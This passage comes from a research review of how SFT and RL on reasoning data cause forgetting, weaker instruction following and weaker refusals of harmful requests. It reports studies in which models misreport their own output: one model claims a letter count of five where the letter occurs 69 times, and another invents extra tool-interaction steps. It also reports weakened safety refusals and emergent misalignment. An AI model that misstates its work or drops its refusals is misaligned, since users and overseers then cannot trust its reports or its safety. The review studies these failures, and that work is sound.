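The model trained on answers without thinking helps separate the effect of long traces from the effect of imitation. It lost as much on IFEval as the model trained on thinking traces, so learning to write long traces cannot be the only cause of that loss. On MC-TACO, only the model trained on thinking traces got much worse. The non-reasoning index can mislead when comparing these models. It is −250 for the model trained without thinking and only −41 for the model trained with it, although the model trained without thinking kept more general skill. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, and that model's small gain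 inflated its score.

Some of the measured loss may not be lost knowledge. HaluEval asks for a "Yes" or a "No", so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 suggests that the SFT models usually failed to give an answer the scoring program could accept. That is still a failure for a user who needs a one-word answer, but it may be much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model's output probabilities had drifted from the base model's. On MATH500 problems, the KL divergence was 0.372 for the SFT model trained without thinking and 0.084 for the RL model. On IFEval prompts, which have nothing to do with the training data, it was 0.283 for the SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model. The RL model drifted less than a quarter as far on these unrelated prompts as on mathematics, while the SFT model drifted about three quarters as far. Some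 drift on unrelated prompts is expected because tasks share weights, but SFT caused much more of it than RL.

The researchers also had each trained model write a response and checked which tokens the base model would have ranked differently. One prompt asked for a resignation email to the user's boss, with a title in double angular brackets. The RL model's response contained 14 such tokens, including the brackets, while the SFT model's contained 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several repetitions of "Wait". Some of the difference may be due to response length, but these words are typical of a mathematics trace and have little use in an email.

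The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the answers' source, because its SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than its RL run, and larger steps can cause more forgetting by themselves. Two other groups tested whether the higher learning rate explains the difference.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT or RL, varying the learning rate and other settings. They trained each copy on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the best trade-offs each method reached, RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while similar gains from SFT came with substantial forgetting. SFT on the science task gave the same trade-off with 7B and 14B models.

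To predict forgetting under either method, the researchers settled on the KL divergence of the old model from the new one, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer could monitor this during training without collecting tests of every skill the model might lose.

They examined the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting most closely in a very small network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. After pretraining it on both, they trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could reach perfect accuracy with many different sets of probabilities. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language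 models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, which they call RL's razor, is that among all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model. As an invented example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answer C 20% of the time. Idealized RL removes C and keeps A and B in the same proportion, giving 75% A and 25% B. The new model's divergence from the old is then ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, the lowest possible for a fully correct solution. If a teacher always writes B, SFT moves the model towards 100% B, which is also fully correct but has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

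The researchers proved a general version of this result for simplified models. The proof concerns the divergence of the new model from the old. Divergence in the opposite direction predicted forgetting best, although in the digit task the two directions predicted it almost equally well. Real neural networks do not satisfy all the assumptions of the proof, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

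If staying close to the old model prevents forgetting, SFT should also be safe when its training answers are close enough. The digit task is simple enough that the researchers could calculate the ideal answer probabilities, which are fully correct and have the smallest possible KL divergence from the old model. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities, called "oracle" SFT, caused even less forgetting than RL. In a separate test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both results support the view that RL protects old skills through the answers it trains on. The oracle test has no direct counterpart for language models, because nobody can calculate the ideal answers for them.

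Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about RL but found a weaker link with KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, on general knowledge or on an arithmetic game called Countdown, and measured the average loss on tasks they had not trained. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

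| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

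Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the models then scored lower on the new task, even with more training. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most runs, and a simpler RL method without advantages also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute RL's resistance to forgetting mainly to on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training.

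The data also have to stay on-policy. A 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points elsewhere after SFT on correct general-knowledge answers that it had written before training began, compared with 0.3 points after RL. Its KL divergence was also almost ten times as large as with RL. In the idealized theory, training on these answers should keep the model close to where it started. The likely reason it didn't is that the model kept training on the same few saved answers after its own probabilities had changed. When the researchers collected new answers from the model before each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

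Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, far less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained with a curve. Part of the gap probably comes from pooling different tasks. On Countdown, an RL model with a divergence of 70.6 lost nothing elsewhere, while an SFT model trained on general knowledge lost 14 points with a divergence of only 3.0. But even within a single task, the model with the larger divergence sometimes forgot less. The 1B Llama model with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points, while one trained on another model's answers had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. KL divergence seems to be a useful warning of forgetting when developers compare similar runs, but no fixed value of it is safe.

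Ordinary training metrics are a worse guide. In the card game, Jin and colleagues taught a Llama model that the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested it with values of 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the new values peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the trained rule kept rising. They saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on a public set of reasoning traces. Between its best checkpoint for general skills and the end of SFT, its IFEval score fell from 61.4 to 52.1. Over the same period, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 37% to 50%, so a developer tracking only mathematics would have seen no reason to stop training.

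### When reinforcement learning also causes forgetting

Chen and colleagues had already seen in a simple simulation that RL starts to damage old skills when the new task is far from anything the model already does. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such damage in real language models. They took their mathematics problems and base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, from Huan and colleagues, and added a chat model from another family, Gemma-3-12B-IT. They also trained one Qwen model on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems.

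| Benchmark | Qwen: before | Qwen: RL on maths | Qwen: RL on maths and code | Gemma: before | Gemma: RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
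| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

RL on mathematics made Qwen worse at using tools, following instructions and recognizing false statements, and made it refuse fewer harmful requests. It also made Qwen better at science and planning. The same training made Gemma better at using tools but worse at science and planning. Adding code to the training helped Qwen with planning but lowered its IFEval score further. SFT did much more damage than RL, cutting IFEval scores to 22.0 in Qwen and 23.9 in Gemma.

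Cheng and colleagues' IFEval result contradicts the earlier study by Huan and colleagues. Both studies used RL to train the same base model on almost the same problems, but IFEval rose slightly in the earlier study, from 69.2 to 70.0, and fell from 66.2 to 59.6 in the later one. The later run was longer (200 steps instead of 140), yet it gained less on AIME 2024. The evaluations must differ too, since the untrained model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one study and 54.3 in the other. Whether a model loses a few points of general skill under RL evidently depends on details that neither study isolates. In both studies, SFT led to much larger losses on IFEval, CoQA and HaluEval.

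Two failures show how varied these losses can be. One tool-use prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made one correct call to the fact-finding tool and stopped. After RL, the model made the same call but then invented further steps of the interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. In a HaluEval question, the model had to check the claim that *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, which the accompanying text dated to the 1840s. The original model correctly flagged the claim as false. The RL model's answer was correctly formatted, but it wrongly accepted the claim.

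### How RL can suppress the strategy another task needs

To explain why RL helps some tasks and harms others, Cheng and colleagues propose a simplified model of reasoning with two stages. The language model chooses a strategy and then carries it out:

P(strategy, answer | request) = P(strategy | request) × P(answer | request, strategy)

RL on mathematics makes the strategies that solve mathematics problems more likely. Other requests that look similar to the model inherit this preference, whether or not those strategies suit them. The theory measures similarity by the overlap c between the model's internal representations of the two requests. During training, the probability of each strategy on the other request changes in this proportion:

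new probability ∝ old probability × (change factor on the training problem)^c

With several training problems, the factors multiply.

In an invented example, a model can either derive an answer step by step or quote a phrase from the user's text and stop. Only deriving earns credit on a mathematics problem, and only quoting earns credit on a reading question. Before training, the model derives on the mathematics problem half the time and quotes on the reading question 80% of the time. The overlap between the two requests is 0.5.

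| Deriving on the mathematics problem | Quoting on the reading question |
|---|---|
| 50% (before training) | 80% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 29% |
| approaching 100% | approaching 0% |

In the second row, for instance, deriving has become 1.8 times as likely on the mathematics problem and quoting 0.2 times as likely. The weights for the reading question are then 0.2 × √1.8 = 0.27 for deriving and 0.8 × √0.2 = 0.36 for quoting, so quoting makes up 57% of the total. The model can still quote, but it does so less and less often, even though the training data contained no reading questions. With zero overlap, training would not have changed how the model answers the reading question. If derivations also earned credit on that question, RL would have improved the score.

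For the general case, add up each strategy's overlaps with all the training problems it can solve. After long training with a very weak KL penalty, only the strategies with the highest total survive on the new request, and they keep their original proportions. If S is the set of survivors and M is the set of strategies that work on the new request, the chance of choosing a working strategy becomes:

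P(working strategy) = P₀(S and M) ÷ P₀(S)

P₀ is the probability before training. If no strategy belongs to both sets, the chance of success is zero because RL has suppressed every strategy that works on the other task. The training data determine which strategies survive, and the starting model determines their proportions. Suppose two strategies survive and only one works on the other task. If the model used the working strategy 10% of the time before training and the other 30%, its chance of success after training is 25%. If those starting rates were swapped, it would be 75%.

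There is some direct evidence that RL narrows the choice of strategies. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL, and used another language model to label the strategy in each response. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, the questions covered mathematics, science and code, not the instruction-following and tool-use tasks where the model got worse, and the researchers did not measure the overlaps or list the working strategies for those tasks. The theory explains how RL can cause forgetting while rewarding only correct answers, but it cannot yet predict which skills a particular training run will damage. It also fits the axolotl example better than the magazine example, where the model seems to have made a worse judgment rather than chosen an unsuitable strategy.

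Under the same assumptions, SFT is riskier because it reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while RL reinforces every strategy that solves the training problems. SFT should therefore do the most damage when the teacher's habits are unlike the student's. Cheng and colleagues trained both models on the same solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10 of them. They suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher came from the same family. That is plausible, but Gemma was also a finished chat model and had more skill to lose on several of these benchmarks.

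## Why do models that reason at length miss instructions?

Forgetting involves a change to a model's weights, but a model can also miss an instruction without one. A reasoning model writes a long text, mostly about the content of the task, before it starts its answer. By then, the user's formatting request may be thousands of tokens back. In several tests, models followed instructions less well when they reasoned first. But the effect depends heavily on the kind of instruction, and some newer models follow instructions much better with thinking on.

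### A closing phrase with one extra word

Zhao and colleagues give an example from LiveBench in which a user asked for the first five steps for installing a toilet, separated by asterisks, followed by a fixed two-sentence ending. The second sentence had to begin with "I can give you next steps". Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reproduced the ending exactly. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the reasoning model trained from it, wrote "the next steps", which broke the rule.

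The reasoning model's trace covers the shut-off valve, the floor nuts, the old wax and whether the user's brother will need help lifting, but not the asterisks or the closing phrase. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model focused on the content and neglected the format, which they consider the main cause of reasoning models' lower IFEval scores.

The example fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The answer had the asterisks and the whole ending, with one extra word, so the model was still using instructions missing from its trace. The two models also have different weights, so the retraining may have caused the error. In fact, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored even lower on IFEval with an empty trace.

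### The same models with and without reasoning

A cleaner test is to give the same model the same request with and without reasoning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Fails* with 15 models, from a 1B Llama model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were ordinary chat models, which the researchers prompted to think step by step about the constraints before answering. They used IFEval's 541 prompts and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 harder instructions in which some requirements depend on others.

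Reasoning lowered the scores of all but one model on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B had the largest IFEval drop, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%), and its built-in thinking mode also scored 90.2%.

The researchers then read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or when it added a helpful explanation or translation that the user had ruled out.

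In one success, the reverse of the toilet example, a user asked for a cover letter that ended with an exact phrase and nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop. With reasoning, its trace included the point that nothing could follow the phrase, and it left the full stop out. So a trace can help with a closing phrase if the model uses it to work out what the rule requires.

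Another published case raises doubts about the scoring. Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as asked, but the response failed the comma rule because its reasoning contained commas. If this happened often, the measured losses are partly an artefact of grading the reasoning along with the answer.

### Attention to the user's constraints

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens when it produces a new one. In each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A long reasoning trace adds many tokens that share this total, which can leave less weight for the constraints.

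To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. They defined constraint attention as the average weight on those words while the model writes its answer. For one layer:

β = average of a(t, j) over all answer tokens t and all constraint tokens j

drop = β without reasoning − β with reasoning

Here a(t, j) is the weight on constraint token j when the model produces answer token t, averaged over the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own weights.

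Attention to the constraints fell in most cases when the model reasoned. The drop was larger on average when reasoning made the response worse than when it made the response better, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention often rose again as the answer began.

Some drop is inevitable, because the measure doesn't adjust for the length of the text. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and attention is spread evenly. Without reasoning, each prompt token gets a weight of 1% when the model generates the first answer token. After a 400-token trace, that weight is 0.2%, even though the constraints still get as much weight as any other token. The contrast between helped and harmed responses is better evidence, since the length of the reasoning hardly predicted which responses got worse. But it is still a correlation, and it comes from only two small models, with 1 and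 1.5 billion parameters.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) provides some related evidence from larger models. It tested open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics problems with earlier, irrelevant problems still in the context. Performance fell, and 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. Old reasoning can therefore keep drawing attention, though the test did not involve formatting rules.

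### Four attempts to recover the losses

Li and colleagues tried four remedies:

- Worked examples: they added three or four corrected failures to the prompt.
- Self-check: the model reviewed its own reasoning and answer against the constraints and revised the answer if necessary.
- Model chooses: the model first decided whether reasoning would help with the request.
- Classifier chooses: a second model, which the researchers trained separately for each model they tested, made that decision.

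These are some of the IFEval scores, in percent:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Worked examples | Self-check | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
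| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The classifier was the most consistent remedy across the two benchmarks, and the researchers recommend it, but they compare it with always reasoning. Compared with never reasoning, it did better on IFEval for only three of the 13 models in their results, and it did about equally well on ComplexBench. For most of these models, a developer who cared only about following instructions could have left reasoning off instead of using the classifier.

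The self-check beat the no-reasoning score for seven of the 13 models on IFEval, but it required a second pass, in which the model used additional reasoning to compare its finished draft with the rules. It worked badly for the smallest chat models and lowered most scores on ComplexBench. When models decided for themselves whether to reason, they chose to do so on most of the requests where it would help, but also on many where it would not.

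### Constraints on mathematics problems

Most of these models were chat models that reasoned only briefly. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason, using the kind of task they were trained for. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas, an answer in Chinese or a fixed closing phrase. A response passed only if it obeyed every rule, whether or not its solution was correct.

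The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.71% of the problems. The rules also made most models worse at math. DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model solved 52.86% of the problems without rules and 31.67% with them, while Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.62% to 70.00%.

For three of the models, the researchers sorted the responses into six groups by trace length, and compliance fell as traces got longer. They then lengthened the 1.5B distilled model's traces directly, adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning so that it would continue. The share of rules it followed on the easiest problems fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

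Training showed a similar trade-off. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, passed 15.95% of the problems before further training, 7.86% after SFT on long traces and 10.48% after RL alone, while its mathematics improved in both cases. The researchers also gave the 1.5B distilled model further RL with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it passed 19.05% of the MathIF problems and averaged 28.73% on separate mathematics tests. With 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.29% and 39.82%. The difference in compliance is only 20 problems out of 420, and the pass rate did not fall with every increase in the limit.

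In the most informative experiment, the researchers added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the user's rules. Qwen3-32B's pass rate rose from 43.81% to 59.29% with no change to its weights, which means that many of its failures were not due to a lost ability. The rate rose even though the trace became slightly longer, which suggests that what matters is how recently the model has seen the rules. But the reminder also lowered the model's accuracy on the mathematics from 70.00% to 63.81%, and a 7B model's from 51.90% to 30.00%.

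### Do longer traces cause more violations?

Fu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning traces make models worse at following instructions, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link. For each model, Li and colleagues correlated the length of its reasoning on each prompt with the change in score that reasoning caused. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across both benchmarks, and most were close to zero.

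Fu and colleagues grouped responses by length but did not separate length from difficulty. Hard problems usually need longer traces, and compliance was also lower on hard problems, so compliance could fall as length rises even if length did no harm. Li and colleagues compared each response with the same model's response to the same prompt without reasoning, which removes much of this problem. However, their prompts were mostly writing tasks, and the traces they published are only a few sentences or paragraphs long. If reasoning starts to reduce compliance only after several thousand tokens, their test could easily have missed it.

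Question difficulty doesn't confound the forced-continuation results, because the questions stayed the same. These results show that forcing a small model to reason past its natural stopping point can make it worse at following instructions, but this may not hold for long traces that a model writes without being forced.

Zhao and colleagues also report that traces were longer where a reasoning model did worse than its parent, but their IFEval figures are mixed. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces averaged 508 tokens where it did worse and 380 where it did better, but OpenThinker-7B's averaged 2,215 where it did worse and 3,145 where it did better. Trace length alone therefore seems a poor guide to whether a model will follow an instruction.

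### Which instructions benefit from thinking

Hybrid models allow a better comparison, because the same weights can answer with thinking on or off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) ran IFEval both ways on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Thinking lowered the Qwen3 scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while three of the Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and the fourth did not change. Individual results changed more than these averages suggest, with between 10% and 24% of prompts switching from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

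Thinking helped with rules that require counting or planning across the whole answer, such as a minimum number of words. It hurt with rules that a single wrong token can break, such as avoiding commas, writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase, as in the toilet example. In the Qwen3 models, scores on the first group rose by 5.3 points and scores on the second fell by 8.5. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so that difference is partly a result of how the rules were grouped. But the same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models, where the first group gained 10.6 to 20.1 points and the second lost 5.3 to 9.6.

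Much of the loss on exact-form rules seems to come from the length of the final answer, since a longer answer has more places to break a rule, for example with a stray comma. The loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when only answers of similar length were compared. The length of the reasoning trace again correlated only weakly with success, positively for some groups and negatively for others.

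Some failures don't fit the attention explanation. One prompt asked for a staff evaluation form with fewer than six uses of the letter i. Qwen3-4B spent most of its trace counting the letter in its planned headings and got a total of five. It then wrote a form that used the letter 69 times and added a note giving the count as five. The model was still keeping track of the rule, but it had counted only the headings and made mistakes even there.

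By late 2026, newer models gained much more from thinking on some tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed one to three checkable rules at different points in conversations of four to ten user turns, and required the final response to obey them all. Thinking raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort, while its average output grew from 767 to 4,088 tokens. Writing a draft in the trace may help because many of the rules require careful control, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Even so, the best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the tasks.

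Xu and colleagues also found that models obeyed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the last one, so distance from the answer did no measurable harm in conversations of this length. This shows that models can keep to a rule across a good deal of intervening text, but it doesn't contradict the benefit of repeating rules after a long mathematics trace.

Thinking does not always help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on character-level tasks.

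### Instructions about the trace itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning itself, for instance to keep it short or in their own language. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each question came with one of six rules for the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals or avoid commas. For comparison, they asked the models to write out their reasoning in the visible response and apply the same rule there.

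On average, the six open reasoning models obeyed the rule 57.3% of the time in the visible response but only 15.6% of the time in the trace. The best, a 235B Qwen3 model, scored 78.7% and 25.0%. No model produced a trace in JSON or all capitals, although DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language. The models could often follow the same rules in visible text, so a lack of ability is not the main problem. Kwon and colleagues suspect the cause is training, because RL rewards correct final answers and developers pay little attention to the form of the trace.

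Compliance in the trace was lower on harder question sets, even after the researchers adjusted for trace length. But the adjusted correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.10, and each model's correlation is based on just five question sets.

Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but every model stayed below 45%. Part of the gain came from shorter second traces, which met the word limit more easily. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples with corrected traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered its accuracy on the questions from 77% to 73%. With several hundred more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

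## Why does harmless reasoning data weaken refusals?

Training a chat model on mathematics problems can make it answer more harmful requests, even though the problems contain nothing about refusing. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of this, because the training changes weights that refusals also depend on. But many of the affected models can still classify a request as harmful when asked, so they have mostly lost the tendency to refuse. Researchers have looked for the cause inside the models and in their reasoning traces, and have also found models that the same kind of training did not harm.

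### Worked solutions and copied answers

Any further training might weaken refusals, whether or not the data contain reasoning. To test this, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,400 school word problems with worked solutions, in *When Thinking Backfires*. They separately trained the same models on a version without the reasoning, which kept each story but replaced the question with one whose answer the model could copy from the text. In one story, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original question is how many clips she sold altogether, and the replacement is what she sold.

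Four of the models were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The other four were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The researchers gave each model the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI before and after training. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and responses that scored 3 or more counted as harmful.

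The table shows how much the share of harmful responses changed, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a second experiment with longer solutions.

| Model | Type | Worked solutions | Copied answers | Long solutions, cleaned | Long solutions, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Dense | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
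| Mistral-7B | Dense | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dense | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | +16.64 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | MoE | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |
| **Average** | | +5.27 | −0.05 | +1.83 | +14.85 |

On average, the copied answers changed nothing, while the worked solutions added 5.27 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causes the harm. However, the effect of copying varied widely between models. It made Mistral-7B and Mixtral, two models from the same company, considerably more harmful, so most of their loss of safety did not require any reasoning in the data. A model-by-model comparison supports the conclusion better than the averages do, because the worked solutions had a worse effect than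 the copied answers in all eight models, by 3 to 11 points. But the copied answers are single sentences, so the models trained on them also saw much less text.

The researchers also tried two smaller sets, one of 401 bare calculations and one of 500 problems on many topics (MATH500). Each raised the average by only about one point. The researchers attribute GSM8K's larger effect to its difficulty, but its questions are not obviously harder than those in MATH500, one of which asks for the polar coordinates of a point. GSM8K also has about 15 times as many examples as MATH500, which may matter more. Reasoning data outside mathematics had a similar effect. In the four dense models, training on logic puzzles raised the share of harmful responses by 5.81 points on average, and common-sense questions raised it by 3.11.

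### Careless reasoning

Yan and colleagues then asked which features of the reasoning weaken refusals. They had GPT-4o-mini search Qwen3-4B's traces for flaws, and sorted the results into three "effort-minimizing patterns": justifying a first answer without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and doing only part of what the user asked.

To test the patterns, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini edit a set of longer GSM8K solutions into a cleaned version with the patterns removed and a careless version with them added, keeping the original final answers in both. Five of the eight models gave fewer harmful responses than before after training on the cleaned solutions, while all eight gave more after training on the careless ones. The two sets were similar in length, so longer reasoning cannot explain the difference. When the researchers split the data by word count, sentence complexity and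 other language features, the gap between cleaned and careless solutions stayed between 21 and 29 points.

The patterns also had an effect without any training. The researchers started each model's response with a sentence that either encouraged or discouraged one of the patterns. The encouraging sentence led to more harmful responses in 19 of 24 comparisons.

The careless solutions are less harmless than ordinary mathematics, though, because the editing instructions asked for a "misbehavior style", with traits such as overconfidence and rationalizing after the fact. Other researchers had already found that training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying it is insecure, can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. The careless solutions may work in a similar way. The experiment shows that these habits can weaken refusals,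 but it doesn't measure how much of the damage from normal reasoning data they cause.

Yan and colleagues also describe mixture-of-experts models as less vulnerable than dense ones, because training on ordinary mathematics raised their harmfulness less on average. But training on the careless solutions raised it more, by an average of about 17 points against 13 for the dense models. This reversal disappears without Mixtral and its dense counterpart. Mixtral became 29 points more harmful even when trained on the cleaned solutions. Four pairs of models are too few to settle whether the architecture matters.

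### Neurons that serve both mathematics and refusals

Each neuron in a language model produces a number, called an activation, for every token the model processes. To find neurons that help a model refuse, Yan and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI request with a copy that stated a malicious purpose, such as a plan to commit a crime with the information. Stating the purpose cut the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that were harmful from 22.94% to 5%. The researchers called the neurons whose activations rose most in the copies "safety-critical."

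Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful responses by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Zeroing these neurons also cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. The same neurons evidently contribute to both safety and mathematics, so training that improves one could disrupt the other.

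The researchers measure this disturbance with a quantity they call reciprocal activation shift (RAS). Let S be the average amount by which activations shrink on harmful requests after training, and M the average amount by which they grow on mathematics problems. Then:

RAS = 2 × S × M ÷ (S + M)

RAS is the harmonic mean of the two shifts, S and M, so it is large only when both are large. If both are 0.2, RAS is 0.2, but if one is 0.38 and the other is 0.02, RAS is only 0.038. All four dense models had a higher RAS after training on the careless solutions than after training on the cleaned ones.

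They also saved eight checkpoints during training on GSM8K and tested how well various measures tracked the rise in harmful responses. These are the correlations:

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | OLMo2-1B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | −0.67 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
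| Growth on mathematics (M) alone | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests (S) alone | −0.46 | 0.48 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

RAS tracked the losses better than KL divergence, which had worked fairly well for forgetting in general. But growth on mathematics alone tracked them nearly as well, and shrinkage on harmful requests predicted almost nothing. Shrinkage should matter more if mathematics were taking over neurons that refusals need. Most of these correlations are also very uncertain because there were only eight checkpoints per model. The switching-off experiment is firmer evidence that the two abilities share neurons, but it does not show that this sharing causes refusals to weaken.

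In Qwen3-4B, the researchers also found attention heads that support refusing. When thinking is off, these heads attend mostly to the empty trace as the model produces its first token. When thinking is on, they attend mostly to the word that opens the assistant's turn. Removing these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random heads did. Training on GSM8K left this shift in attention almost unchanged but reduced the refusal signal at the empty trace by 44%. The shift may therefore help explain why the same model refuses less with thinking on, but training must weaken refusals in some other way.

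### Excuses in the reasoning trace

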